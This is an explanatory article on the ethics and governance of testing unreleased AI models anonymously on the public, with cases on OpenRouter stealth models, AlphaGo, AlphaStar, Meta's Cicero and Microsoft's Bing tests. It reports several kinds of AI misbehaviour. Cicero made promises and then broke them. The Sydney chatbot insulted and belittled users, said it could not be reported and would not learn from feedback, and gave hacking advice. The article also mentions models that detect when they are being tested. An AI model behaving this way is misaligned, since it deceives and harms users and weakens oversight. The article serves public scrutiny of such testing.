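# Anonymous Testing of Unreleased AI Models on the Public: Ethics and Governance

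## What it means to test an unreleased model anonymously on the public

In an anonymous public test, the tester tries an AI system on members of the public while hiding which model it is, who developed it or that AI is involved. AI companies run such tests on chatbots, coding models and image generators, mostly in the weeks before a launch. Laboratories that build game-playing systems and academic researchers have also run them, for somewhat different reasons.

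In late August 2026, a programmer could take part in an anonymous model test during ordinary work. OpenRouter, a gateway that forwards requests to many companies' models, had just listed a free model called Ox Alpha, which popular coding tools could connect to. OpenRouter wrote in its *Ox Alpha* listing that the model came from a third party who had "chosen to remain anonymous during this preview" and who would keep all prompts and answers but not train on them. Suppose the programmer asks for help with a bug. The coding tool sends the relevant files, which belong to the programmer's employer, and a company that nobody at the firm can name now holds a copy. OpenRouter later updated the listing to identify the developer as Z.ai, a Chinese company, and the model as its GLM-5.3-Flash.

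This programmer knew that an AI was writing the answers, that the model was a preview and that somebody would store the code. The only thing the programmer didn't know was who that was. People in other tests have known much less, or different things.

### What a tester can hide

When a company tests a new version in its own chat product without naming it, users can't tell which model is answering, but they know whose product they are using, whose privacy policy covers them and where to complain. If the company also hides that it made the model, users no longer know any of these things. Both kinds of test have a hidden model identity, meaning that people know they are using an AI but not which model it is or, in the second case, who made it. Ox Alpha was a stealth model, which is a model that a developer offers to the public under a codename without giving its own name.

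Hidden AI involvement is different because people do not know they are dealing with an AI. Believing the other party is human, they have no reason to consider precautions they could otherwise take, such as discounting its claims, withholding private details or ending the conversation.

A test can hide which participant is an AI while disclosing the system's name and maker. In 2019 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, entered its system AlphaStar in ranked online matches of the strategy game StarCraft II. The game's publisher, Blizzard Entertainment, announced this to players beforehand in *DeepMind Research on Ladder*, which gave the system's name and maker. Players who opted in could not tell which of their opponents was AlphaStar. Ox Alpha's users, by contrast, knew they were using an AI but did not know its real name or who made it.

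### Whom a test can affect

Users of stealth models get free access in exchange for their data, as OpenRouter states in its *Stealth Program End User License Agreement*, updated in September 2026. The Next Web's *A free AI model is winning over developers* pointed out during the Ox Alpha preview that a European business has to sign a contract with a named data processor and assess where its data goes, and that it can do neither when the provider is anonymous.

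In other tests, the person is an opponent or a conversation partner rather than a user in this sense. AlphaStar's opponents risked a small but real loss, since a defeat lowered their matchmaking rating as usual. The stakes in a conversation are harder to measure. A person may confide something or change an opinion because they mistakenly believe a fellow human is listening.

Bystanders are people who never chose to use the system but are affected by a test or have their data entered into it. The employer's code in the example may contain a colleague's name in a comment, or a file of customer records left in the wrong folder. Under its stealth terms, OpenRouter passes any personal data in a prompt, including third parties' data, to the anonymous provider and requires the user to warrant that everyone concerned has given the necessary consent. It also replaces the user's identity with a scrambled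 code and forbids providers from using the code to identify the user, but this does little to protect a customer named in the prompt.

Even if a provider promises not to train on prompts, any prompts it keeps can still leak. Over several months in 2026, researchers at the security company Dragos sent about two million prompts containing fake credentials to widely used AI services, then watched for anyone trying to use the credentials. At least three providers showed signs of a breach, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), and OpenRouter dropped three providers after the report. The finding did not concern stealth models in particular, but a firm can't check a provider's security record without knowing which provider it is.

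### Where an anonymous test falls on the way to a launch

A model normally reaches the public in steps. The developer's staff first test it for faults and compare variants, the versions from which the developer will choose one to release. Outside testers often follow. They may be security specialists, experts in some field or selected customers, and they generally know whose model they are testing. Both steps consist largely of staged evaluations, which use prepared tasks or recruited participants and are run apart from ordinary use. The developer may then offer a named preview before general release. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, for example, provide for "Beta Services", pre-release features that customers get temporarily and "as-is", under the company's name.

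An anonymous test usually precedes the named preview or replaces it, but no rule sets the timing, and some developers have tested models on the public quite early. In August 2025 Google put an image model under the codename Nano Banana on Chatbot Arena (by then renamed LMArena, and now Arena), a site where visitors compare unnamed models. *How Nano Banana got its name* (Marini, 2026) recounts that the team was still fixing bugs and running evaluations only days earlier. The Chinese company Xiaomi went further with its stealth model Hunter Alpha, which appeared on OpenRouter in March 2026. Xiaomi later described it as an "early internal test build" (RTHK, 2026). Within days of its appearance, users had put more than 160 billion tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) through it, according to a news story carried by LexisNexis.

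A preview and an anonymous test differ mainly in the developer's obligations. Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, sets out the rules for both. A developer that wants a named early release must announce it, commit to making the model generally available within two weeks of the score and confirm in writing that the public will get the identical model. An anonymous test requires none of this. Arena gives the model a codename, collects votes (at least 1,000, unless the developer withdraws the model first), reports the results privately and takes the model down. The public uses the model in both cases, but in an anonymous test it cannot hold the developer to anything until the developer identifies itself.

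Arena calls a model "unreleased" if its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, are not open and no public service or programming interface offers it. This works for Arena's purposes, but it would exclude Ox Alpha, which anyone with an OpenRouter account could use. It makes more sense to call a model, or a version of one, unreleased until its developer offers it publicly under its own name.

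### Why testers hide identities

Developers mostly say they test anonymously to avoid brand bias. GeekPark's *有头有脸的大模型公司，集体搞起“匿名公测”* (2026), a Chinese article on well-known companies that test anonymously, reports that some people give a famous company's model several extra chances, while others will not even try a model from a company they dislike. Without the name, they see only whether the code runs. Experimenters call this blinding, which means hiding a fact that might sway participants or judges.

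There is decent evidence that labels sway judges, though it fits this case imperfectly. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), people and 13 AI models judged literary passages with no labels, with correct labels, or with the AI's text passed off as human. Without labels, the AI judges picked the AI's passage 49.4% of the time, which is about chance. With labels, both human and AI judges favoured whatever they believed was human work, even when the label credited "an award-winning AI". But this is a preference for people over machines, not for one company over another. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) tested company labels, but only with AI judges. Without labels, Google's Gemini preferred Claude's texts in 11.32% of cases. When the texts carried a maker's name, it preferred those labelled as Claude's in 51.35%. Neither experiment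 tests whether a human programmer rates the same code higher with a famous name on it, though that seems likely.

Blinding is also imperfect, because users of stealth models study error messages and the way a model splits text into tokens to guess who made it. Many wrongly took Hunter Alpha for the work of DeepSeek, a better-known Chinese laboratory, while one user quoted by NDTV doubted it because an older DeepSeek model was "much better". These people were still judging the model against a brand.

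AlphaStar's testers had another worry, that people behave differently when they know an AI is present. According to Blizzard Entertainment, DeepMind wanted matches in which players used their usual mix of strategies. "We wanted this to be like a blind experiment," David Silver, who co-led the project, told Scientific American. A player who knows that the opponent is a machine may go looking for a machine's weaknesses, and the result then tells DeepMind little about how the system fares in an ordinary game. (Models can have the same trouble in reverse: some can tell when they are being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness.)

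A developer may also want outside feedback before it is ready to announce a product, set a price or answer questions from the press. Roo Code, which makes coding tools, assumes in *We Shipped a Stealth Model in 24 Hours Without Leaking the Provider*, its post about OpenRouter's first stealth models, that skilled users will work out where a model comes from. It describes the realistic aim as "we control the timeline of the announcement". Anonymity also protects the developer's reputation, because the developer can withdraw a disappointing model without necessarily being linked to the failure.

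Secrecy also attracts attention. Marini describes weeks of speculation about who had made Google's codenamed model, until Google employees began dropping hints with banana pictures. GeekPark argues that this attention is much of the reason Chinese companies test models anonymously abroad. Foreign developers have heard of many of these companies but never used their models, and they will try a mysterious free model when a press release would not persuade them to. In April 2026 the Chinese company Alibaba entered a video model called HappyHorse in a blind ranking with no company name attached. It reached first place, and a few days later Alibaba said the model was its own.

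A free preview under the company's own name would collect usage data just as well as an anonymous test, so testers' wish for data is no reason for anonymity. A codename is enough to address brand bias, launch dates and publicity, so none of these is a reason to hide that people are dealing with an AI. Only the wish to see people behave normally calls for hiding that, and even DeepMind, which had that wish, warned its players first.

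### The vocabulary of consent and review

Software companies constantly experiment on their users, usually through A/B tests, which show different versions of a product to different groups and compare what people do. In September 2026, for example, Arena tested a simpler layout on some of its visitors. Few people would expect a company to ask for their consent before changing a layout. It is less clear that a company can skip asking when it tests an unreleased model whose faults nobody fully knows.

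Research with human participants follows a stricter norm of informed consent, which means agreeing to take part after learning the purpose, the risks, and how one's data will be used. US federal rules, as reproduced in Michigan State University's *HRPP Manual Section 6-4*, entitle prospective participants to the information "a reasonable person would want to have" in order to decide. General notice is weaker because it only warns people that a test may occur, without saying when or in which interaction. For example, Blizzard told players that AlphaStar was coming and let them opt in, but kept the timing secret.

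In a debriefing after the study, the researcher tells participants what was hidden and why, and often lets them withdraw their data. Athabasca University's *Principle H*, a teaching page that quotes the American Psychological Association's 1982 rules, adds that the investigator should try to clear up any misconceptions. OpenRouter later named Z.ai, which partly debriefed the users who went back to look at the listing.

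An ethics review is an independent examination, before a study begins, of its risks to the people in it. Reviewers look closely at concealment. According to Athabasca University's *Principle E*, the same 1982 rules require investigators who want to deceive participants to consider first whether the study's value justifies it and whether a method without deception would work, and to explain themselves to participants as soon as possible. A safety review is a check of the model's dangers, by the developer or by outsiders, before people outside the developer can use it. Passing one review is little evidence of passing the other, since a harmless chatbot can still deceive the people it talks to, and volunteers can consent to a study of a dangerous model.

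### The cases

The subject extends slightly beyond strictly unreleased models. AlphaStar was a research system that was not headed for a product launch. University of Zurich researchers used models already on the market to run AI accounts that secretly argued with people on the discussion site Reddit. Both cases belong here because the testers put a system to a use that nobody had yet tried on the public, and concealed it. To the people who encounter it, an existing model secretly put in a new role can be as unfamiliar as a new model.

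The cases begin with hidden AI players in online Go, StarCraft II and the negotiation game Diplomacy, followed by a Bing chatbot that Microsoft tested in India without announcing it. On Chatbot Arena, users vote between two unnamed models, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) revealed that a few favoured developers could test many variants there in private. The Reddit experiment is the only case in which people argued in earnest with an AI they took for a human. Stealth models on OpenRouter, such as Ox Alpha, are the newest kind of case and take in more of other people's data than any other.

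## Hidden AI players in online Go, StarCraft II and Diplomacy

Online games are an easy place to hide an AI, since people play strangers under nicknames, and the server keeps score. DeepMind hid one among Go players at the end of 2016 and another among StarCraft II players in 2019. In 2022 Meta entered one in a league of the negotiation game Diplomacy. The opponents had very different amounts of warning, so the three tests give some evidence of how much a researcher loses by telling people beforehand that an AI may turn up, which is otherwise mostly guesswork.

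### Go: "Master" plays the professionals

By late 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo had beaten two professionals at the board game Go: Fan Hui and then Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Both men knew they were playing a program. On 29 December DeepMind put an improved prototype on the online Go server Tygem under the name Magister. DeepMind changed the name to Master the next day and moved to a second server, FoxGo, on 1 January. According to 9to5Google, the account played only professionals in Asia.

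DeepMind gave these players no general warning that they were facing an AI, though Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, reportedly knew in advance that Master was AlphaGo. Master played about ten games a day with hardly a pause and kept winning, and Scientific American's *Secret Test of Google AI Bot Stops Top Go Players* reported that players had a hunch it was a program. They were less sure whose program it was, because Chinese and South Korean scientists were also trying to build one. After losing to Master, the Chinese professional Gu Li offered 100,000 yuan, then about $14,400, to any human who could beat it, but nobody won the money.

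Master never lost, but sources differ on how many games it played. The European Go Federation's *Mysterious Tygem user Master(P) turns out to be AlphaGo* reports 60 wins, while CGTN's *Who's next?* reports 61 matches, including one draw. The extra game seems to be one against Chen Yaoye, which some reports scored as a tie after Chen's network connection timed out.

The test measured only whether the prototype could beat top professionals in fast games. Most games allowed 20 or 30 seconds a move, though DeepMind offered the elderly Nie Weiping a minute. Rémi Coulom, who develops Go programs, told Scientific American that a fast pace favours the computer, but that he still expected results in fast games to correlate strongly with results in slow tournament games. A record of 60 wins and no losses also can't show how much stronger the winner is.

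On 4 January 2017, near the end of the run, Aja Huang, the DeepMind engineer who was entering Master's moves, wrote in a public chatroom that Master was AlphaGo. The Next Web (2017) reported that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, then confirmed this on Twitter the same day. In his statement, reproduced in the American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo confirmed as Master/Magister* (2017), Hassabis described "unofficial online games at fast time controls" with a new prototype, "to check that it's working as well as we hoped." He said the unofficial testing was complete and promised official, full-length games later in the year. He also thanked "everyone who played our accounts", as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Google's AlphaGo AI has been secretly dominating online Go players* (2017), but gave no reason for the secrecy.

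The games were unofficial, so the opponents had little to lose materially, but losing in public could hurt their reputations. A champion who loses to an unknown account looks worse than one who loses to AlphaGo, although in this case only for a few days. The blow to their confidence may have been larger. Gu Li wrote that AlphaGo had "completely subverted the control and judgment of us Go players", and another player, Ali Jabarin, said he met Ke Jie after Ke's defeat and heard him repeat that "it's too strong", according to Fortune (2017). But it is hard to blame the concealment for this, because Ke Jie apparently knew what he was playing and was shocked anyway.

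The players also benefited. AlphaGo had played only about a dozen public games before then, and professionals could now study dozens more, with moves that the British player Niall Cardin called "really new and surprising".

### StarCraft II: agreeing to a match without knowing which

In StarCraft II, two players build armies in real time, each seeing only part of the map. DeepMind's AlphaStar beat two professionals in test matches in December 2018, but critics objected that it was faster and more precise than any person. For its next test, on the public ranking ladder, DeepMind limited it to 22 actions in any five seconds and made it view the map through a camera, as human players do.

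AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* dates the public announcement to 10 July 2019. European players could then opt in through a pop-up window in the game, and could change their choice at any time from the menu for one-on-one matches. The matchmaking system paired AlphaStar with opponents under its normal rules, which depend on skill and on who is online. Blizzard Entertainment would not say how many games AlphaStar would play. Players who had opted in therefore knew before each match that their opponent could be a machine, though it very probably wasn't.

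Matches against AlphaStar counted toward players' ratings, so people had a reason to try their best, and AlphaStar earned a rating on the same scale as everyone else. If these matches had not counted, players could also have identified them by checking whether their rating had changed.

Blizzard also told players that AlphaStar would not learn from the games and that DeepMind would publish replays with its research. DeepMind supplied a separate privacy notice, which a player copied into the forum thread *You can now play StarCraft 2 against DeepMind*. Under the notice, DeepMind would receive each replay with the player's skill level and the date, and would remove usernames, user IDs and chat. DeepMind acknowledged that some players might still be identifiable and that staff might see names during live games. The player who posted the notice decided to opt out "out of spite", while others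 in the thread thought the worry silly. Players did not have to justify their concerns to stay out of the test.

"The majority of players opted in," the researchers wrote in their Nature paper, as quoted in Vice's *DeepMind's 'Starcraft II' AI Is Now Better Than 99.98% of Human Players*. The headline misstates the paper's figure, which is 99.8%.

DeepMind tested three versions of AlphaStar, its StarCraft II player. The first had only learned to imitate human games, and was already better than about 84% of active players. The second, after 27 days of further training, placed in the top 0.5%. The last had trained for 44 days and played 30 matches with each of the three races, armies with different units and strengths. It won 61 of the 90 matches, often against professionals, with 25 wins as the Protoss and 18 each as the Terrans and the Zerg. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) reports that this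 version ranked above 99.8% of active players and reached Grandmaster, the top rank, with all three races.

For a while, players learned to recognise AlphaStar, or at least its accounts. In late July they picked out three with "barcode" names, strings of capital I's and lower-case l's that look nearly identical on screen. People who want to hide also use such names, so the names alone didn't prove the accounts were AlphaStar's. But Gong (2019), in *Where's AlphaStar?*, reported that two of the accounts had each won 53 of 60 matches and the third 52. In replays, none used control groups, the shortcuts human players use to select a set of units with one keystroke. Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* adds that players noticed the accounts had played exactly the same number of games over a similar period, and that replays showed actions a person could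 hardly perform.

People mostly identified the agent after its matches, from statistics and recordings, which is much weaker evidence that a player could tell during a game. Still, these identifications ended the blinding for the second version after about 50 games. DeepMind stopped that evaluation while the agent's rating was still rising, so the top-0.5% figure is probably a little low. For the last version, DeepMind switched accounts regularly, and the agent completed all 90 games.

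Players learned the outcome on 30 October 2019, when DeepMind published the paper and released the replays. Those who had faced AlphaStar in July had waited about three months, and Blizzard's notice had never promised to tell players which match had been against it. This was a limited debriefing, but the players had agreed in advance not to know, and all they had left to learn was whether a particular opponent had been an AI.

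### Diplomacy: an AI that asks for help

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players each control a European power and compete for the map's 34 supply centres. Each turn, players talk privately in pairs and then submit their orders simultaneously. A unit often can't advance without support from another player's unit, so players have to make deals, though no rule obliges them to keep their word.

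Meta's system, Cicero, used the board and its conversations to predict what the other players would do. It then chose a move for itself and a move it wanted from the player it was addressing. A language model wrote a message based on these two moves, and filters discarded messages that made no sense or would give away too much. Meta had trained the language model on 40,408 past games from the site webDiplomacy, which contained nearly 13 million messages.

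*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022), published in Science by Meta's team, reports that Cicero played 40 games against 82 different people in a webDiplomacy league between 19 August and 13 October 2022. The format was fast, with five minutes for each round of negotiation and games that finished within two hours. Cicero sent 5,277 messages. It averaged 25.8% of the points in a game, while its opponents averaged 12.4%. An even split among seven players would be about 14.3%.

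Cicero finished second among the 19 participants who played five or more games, and in the top 10% of those who played more than one. It ranked tenth by average score among all 83 competitors, but six of the nine people above it had played only one game. It also won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants.

The players lost some evenings and some league standing. The best human in the tournament finished second to an AI that nobody had announced.

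It is harder to say what these players knew beforehand than in the other two tests. webDiplomacy told its users that it took part in AI research and that certain game modes let them play against AI agents. A user could easily read this general notice as meaning that AI opponents appeared only in those modes. Meta's researchers state in *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) that they did not explicitly tell participants that a particular game included an agent. Players also could not see one another's usernames during play.

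The site's operators knew far more. They had removed names and other personal details from the old games before giving them to Meta, and Cicero connected to live games through an interface that removed such details from incoming messages. They could hardly have built that interface without knowing that an agent would be playing. In a question-and-answer session on Reddit, Meta, posting as MetaAI_Official, wrote that members of the online Diplomacy community had designed the league. It credited a colleague named Markus, who had close ties to that community, with a central part in organising the effort. Some of the people looking after the players' interests therefore seem to have been helping with the test as well. Their involvement may have made the test kinder, but it isn't the same as an independent ethics review.

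After the experiments ended, Meta told all participants that they had played with an AI, asked for their consent to publish their interactions, and gave them a way to contact the researchers. By then, someone who had played on the first day had gone about eight weeks without knowing. Because Meta asked for consent only after people had played, it covered publication but not participation.

No message during Cicero's games indicated that a player thought they were dealing with an AI, though one person mentioned after a game that one of its accounts might be a bot. Cicero made mistakes, including sending messages that contradicted its own plans. Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that players didn't remark on these because of time pressure and because people make similar mistakes.

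### Why it matters more when the AI is negotiating

Unlike Go and StarCraft II, Diplomacy requires players to decide whether to trust each other. In Go, both players can see the whole position, and a good reply to a move is good whoever played the move. StarCraft II players have to guess what their opponents are hiding, but they do not have to rely on what anyone tells them. A Diplomacy player may leave a border undefended because someone has promised not to attack, and that decision depends partly on who made the promise and why they might keep it.

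One reason to trust a human ally is that they want to keep your trust. Cicero reasoned about dialogue only in terms of the current turn's actions, and Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that it did not model how its messages might affect a relationship over the rest of a game. A player who thought "she won't betray me now, because she'll need me later" was relying on a motive that Cicero did not have in the usual form.

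Meta's defence is that it made Cicero largely honest, in that its messages reflected the move it planned at the time. But Cicero recalculated its plans whenever it sent or received a message and played the last one, so it could promise support that it planned to give and then attack a few minutes later. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) casts further doubt on how far partners could rely on Cicero's messages. The researchers ran 24 games between people and Cicero and converted the messages into a structured form to compare what players promised with what they did. Cicero won 20 of the games, according to USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024), but its messages were often incoherent and did not reflect its intentions.

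Diplomacy players accept that others may lie to them about armies and alliances, and the damage from those lies stays within the game. This makes Cicero's league a much milder case than an AI arguing under cover on a forum, where people have not agreed to be deceived. But just as accepting bluffs in poker does not mean accepting a marked deck, accepting lies about armies and alliances does not mean accepting a false impression of what one is talking to.

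Unlike moves in Go, messages between allies in Diplomacy may contain private information. The same *Supplementary Materials* acknowledge that messages on the site could include personal conversations that players would not want revealed. Such conversations remain personal even after names and contact details are removed. Meta's team also worried that an agent that learns to steer people toward its plans could be used to cheat them outside a game. They thought Cicero's potential for manipulation was limited to plans on the board, but called for more research before anyone used the technique in the real world.

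### How much science a warning would have cost

Telling a player that their opponent in a particular match is an AI ends the blinding, while general notice that some opponents may be AIs leaves it in place. Most arguments for secrecy apply only to telling players match by match. General notice could harm the test only indirectly, by making players suspicious or leading them to try to identify the AI.

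Disclosing that Master was an AI would probably have done almost no harm to the test. Suspicion was widespread by the end, and Master kept winning. Ke Jie, who reportedly knew he was playing an AI, lost all three of his online games. In May 2017 the same version of AlphaGo played him openly in a formal match and won three games to none. One player is a small sample, but he was the best available, and there is no sign that knowing helped him. Announcing that AlphaGo would be playing on Tygem that week might even have brought stronger opposition, because professionals could have prepared lines of play to confuse a program. DeepMind would mainly have lost the ability to keep a poor result quiet if the prototype had turned out to be weak.

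The drawbacks of notifying players are easier to estimate for StarCraft II, because DeepMind did notify them. Players went looking for AlphaStar and found it, and DeepMind had to cut one evaluation short. It then rotated its accounts and got its result. Notice may also have affected the results more subtly, since the people who opted in could have differed from those who did not, or could have played a little differently out of suspicion. Neither effect is likely to have been large, because most players opted in and the test matches were scattered among ordinary matches on a ladder with 90,000 players.

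Some players complained instead that the test was too secret. Vice's *DeepMind's 'StarCraft II' AI Will Soon Take on Regular Players* pointed out that anonymity could prevent people from studying AlphaStar's matches and finding ways to beat it. That April, OpenAI had run an open test of its program for the game Dota 2. It won 99.4% of its games, but players studied the replays, adapted and won 42. In the Blizzard forum thread *AlphaStar paper is out*, one participant argued that a strategy's win rate shifts over time, so a short run of games is weak evidence. Another replied that ladder accounts are hard to track even when they have recognisable names.

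The critics have a point, because concealing an AI gives a cleaner measure of how well it does against people who play as usual, but doesn't show how well it holds up once people know it is there and look for its faults. For many purposes the second result is more useful. In January 2019 the professional Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz played a live match against a version of AlphaStar, knowing what it was, and won by exploiting a blatant failure in how it managed its units. Even after the ladder test, Dave Churchill, an AI researcher in Canada, suspected that AlphaStar was vulnerable to strategies it had not seen.

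Meta had the strongest case for not telling players about its bot, Cicero. Its researchers wanted to see how well Cicero could pass as a human in a blind setting, and they expected that players who knew about the bot would try to identify it and then favour it or shun it. The second reason had some support from earlier experiments with a version of Diplomacy that has no dialogue, where a number of players commented that they had tried to find the agent so that they could attack it. A player who spots the machine in Go or StarCraft II still has to beat it alone, but in Diplomacy that player can tell the other five, and six players acting together will defeat any opponent. Cicero's score would then mostly reflect how players felt about bots, and very little of how well it played.

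Cicero's league was small, which made this worse. AlphaStar's few matches were spread across a very large ladder. Cicero played 40 games with six opponents each, and only 82 people filled those 240 seats, so each of them met it about three times on average. Under general notice, they would often have been right to suspect somebody at the table. They would also have accused the wrong people, and a newcomer with stilted English could have been attacked for two hours for sounding like a machine.

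A warning would therefore have affected the experiment, though probably less than Meta feared. Players who tried to identify the agent in the earlier experiments often failed. Dialogue gives more clues, but Cicero played 40 games with dialogue and drew only one recorded suspicion. Wongkamjan and colleagues also concluded that Cicero relied mainly on strategy and had trouble with deception and persuasion. Trust still helped somewhat. Meta compared Cicero's final orders with the ones it would have given before anyone had spoken that turn, and found that talking raised the number of successfully coordinated moves between Cicero and other players from about 2.1 to 2.6 a game. Its human opponents managed about 3.5. A warning would have put that gain at risk, along with any protection Cicero had from other players uniting against it.

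Meta's other reason, the wish to see whether Cicero could pass as human, arguably favors disclosure. Players who don't suspect an AI are less likely to notice one, especially in five-minute turns, so Cicero's going undetected was not very impressive. Passing among players who knew that one of them might be an AI would have been a harder test and stronger evidence.

A November 2022 blog post, *FAIR made an agent capable of playing Diplomacy well at blitz speed*, praised the work and accepted that a warning would probably have changed how people interacted. Its author wanted the study repeated with a warning, to see whether good players could find the AI's weaknesses or would ally against it. Meta could have built this comparison into the league by asking everyone at sign-up to agree to a season in which some games might include an AI, then announcing the AI's presence in half of Cicero's games.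 With 20 games on each side, the comparison would have been rough, but Meta would have had some measurement of how disclosure affected play instead of only an expectation.

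## Microsoft's unannounced Bing chatbot in India and review before public testing

The hidden players in online games could do little harm beyond lowering an opponent's rating. A chatbot in a search engine has to respond to whatever people type, so its developer knows much less about what could go wrong. In February 2023 Microsoft launched a chatbot in its search engine, Bing, using a model from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. It then emerged that Microsoft had been testing versions of the chatbot on people in India and elsewhere without announcing the tests. These people knew they were talking to a Bing chatbot but not which model was answering, which makes this a case of hidden model identity. There is also little sign that they knew they were testers.

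### A complaint on the support forum

On 23 November 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT, a user in India named Deepa Gupta complained on Microsoft's support forum about a rude chatbot called "Sidney", a misspelling of Microsoft's code name, Sydney. The forum has since gone offline, but *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving* (Willison, 2023) links to an archived copy.

Gupta had told the chatbot that Sophia, a humanoid robot project, was better than Bing's AI. According to The Decoder, the chatbot became "very rude", and when Gupta threatened to report it, it responded with more insults. "You cannot report me to anyone," it wrote, adding that nobody would listen and that Gupta was "irrelevant and doomed". It also wrote, "I do not learn or change from your feedback," and kept returning to an imaginary battle between Sophia and its own creator.

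The chatbot's prediction that nobody would listen was nearly correct. Matsakis (2023) reports in *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot 'Sydney'* that another user wanted the bot "removed or fixed completely". The customer service representative answering questions on the forum asked, "Is this regarding a Bing issue?", apparently because nobody had told her about the test.

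The thread attracted wide attention only after the launch, when Ben Schmidt, a vice president at Nomic, found it. Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have known about Bing Chat's unhinged responses months ago* reported that Microsoft had tested the chatbot in India and Indonesia. Around the same time, Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, tweeted that "Sydney was running in several markets for a year with no one complaining". He later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases. Microsoft told Matsakis that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, using "earlier models", and that what it learned had helped with the new Bing. When Fortune (2023) covered Gupta's thread that February, it was still public on Microsoft's forum.

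The two complaints show that the chatbot's hostility was visible eleven weeks before the launch, in a place that Microsoft's staff were supposed to read. Judging how common it was would also require an estimate of how many people used the test versions.

### Whether GPT-4 skipped its safety review

OpenAI announced GPT-4, its most capable model at the time, in March 2023. Microsoft then confirmed that the Bing preview had been running an early version of it for five weeks (Fortune, 2023). So even people who joined the announced preview had not known which model they were using.

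Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint body, the Deployment Safety Board, to review such models. By Microsoft's account, the companies set up the board's procedures in 2021 and agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review "in advance of their first release or downstream deployment". Part of the reviewers' job was to discover what a model could do. Microsoft says GPT-4 went through this process.

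In June 2024, a group of current and former OpenAI employees told the New York Times they were worried about the company's safety culture. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had worked in OpenAI's governance division. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found only one specific complaint from him in the Times article, which was that "some employees believed" Bing had received a new version of GPT-4 that nobody had tested properly.

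Microsoft spokesperson Frank Shaw denied this, telling the New York Times that the tests in India had not involved GPT-4. The company later confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, according to Madhyamam, an Indian news outlet that summarised a New Yorker investigation.

Other reports add that Microsoft ran the test without the joint board's approval. Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception*, relaying a Wall Street Journal account, reports that OpenAI's own board of directors was not told about the test. An independent director heard about it from an employee after a board meeting that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had attended without mentioning the test. Madhyamam identifies the director as Tasha McCauley and reports that OpenAI had advised Microsoft against the test. The researcher Jacob Hilton described the incident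 as "kind of completely ignored".

Microsoft's reversal confirms that it tried GPT-4 on Bing users in India. The claims that the test lacked approval and that OpenAI advised against it are still allegations, and they come from OpenAI's side of a partnership that was not always friendly. They are still fairly credible because the accounts are consistent with each other and Microsoft's first denial was wrong.

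Gupta may not have been talking to GPT-4, because Microsoft had used the name Sydney for years with earlier models. The insults in the thread closely resemble those users received in February, which suggests the same model or a closely related one, but similar instructions might have given a different model a similar character.

Microsoft's claim that GPT-4 went through the joint review is also compatible with the allegation, because the board could have reviewed the model after the test in India and before the launch in February. In that case, whether Microsoft followed the rule depends on what "first release" means. Microsoft may have followed it if the term means a product launch, but the review came too late if it means the public's first use of the model.

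The dispute over the test in India was one of several involving this review board. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, Altman told OpenAI's directors in winter 2022 that the review board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but the director Helen Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Altman also reportedly told a colleague that OpenAI's legal team thought a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, didn't need the board's review, but the company's top lawyer contradicted him.

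The GPT-4 Turbo episode came up again in May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. David Schizer, a nonprofit governance expert hired by Musk's lawyers, testified on the assumption that the lawyers' account of events was true. Piedmont Exedra reported him saying that a board can't accept a skipped safety review even if the model later proves safe. This seems right for the test in India too, because whoever lets the public use a model has to rely on what is known beforehand, and a good outcome doesn't show that anyone had checked the model's safety.

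### What a review could have caught

In five minutes, a reviewer could have tried the test suggested by Gupta's thread, telling the chatbot that a rival is better and then threatening to report it. Much of what users found after the launch was no harder to find. In an AFP report carried by The Jakarta Post (2023), users said that Bing had given advice on hacking a Facebook account, helped with plagiarising an essay and told a racist joke. Professional testers routinely ask chatbots for such things. Microsoft also had a precedent in the Twitter bot it released in 2016, which was soon using racial slurs and which it took down in less than 24 hours. Matsakis, who recalls that episode, found it "bewildering" that Microsoft hadn't caught the new chatbot's more obvious flaws.

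Reviewers would have needed more patience to find the problems that appeared in long conversations. After the launch, Microsoft explained that sessions of 15 or more questions could send the chatbot off course and admitted that it had not foreseen people using it for "social entertainment", according to Engadget's *Microsoft explains Bing's bizarre AI chat behavior*. A reviewer who argued with the chatbot for an hour would have a good chance of encountering its Sydney persona, but one who thought of it as a search engine would probably miss this by asking only two or three questions about flights or restaurants.

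Some faults would probably have escaped any review in 2022. In February 2023 the chatbot insisted to some users that the year was still 2022. That would have been correct during the tests the previous November, so a reviewer would have had to change the date to see the problem. Gupta's thread had already shown that the chatbot refused to accept correction. Other failures depended on the publicity around the launch. When AFP asked the chatbot about a news report on its wild claims, it replied that the story was part of a "smear campaign against me and Microsoft". It also insulted Matt O'Brien, an Associated Press reporter, over the agency's earlier coverage. GBH (2023) reported that it called him ugly and short and compared him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin. No such coverage existed before the launch, though reviewers could have planted some.

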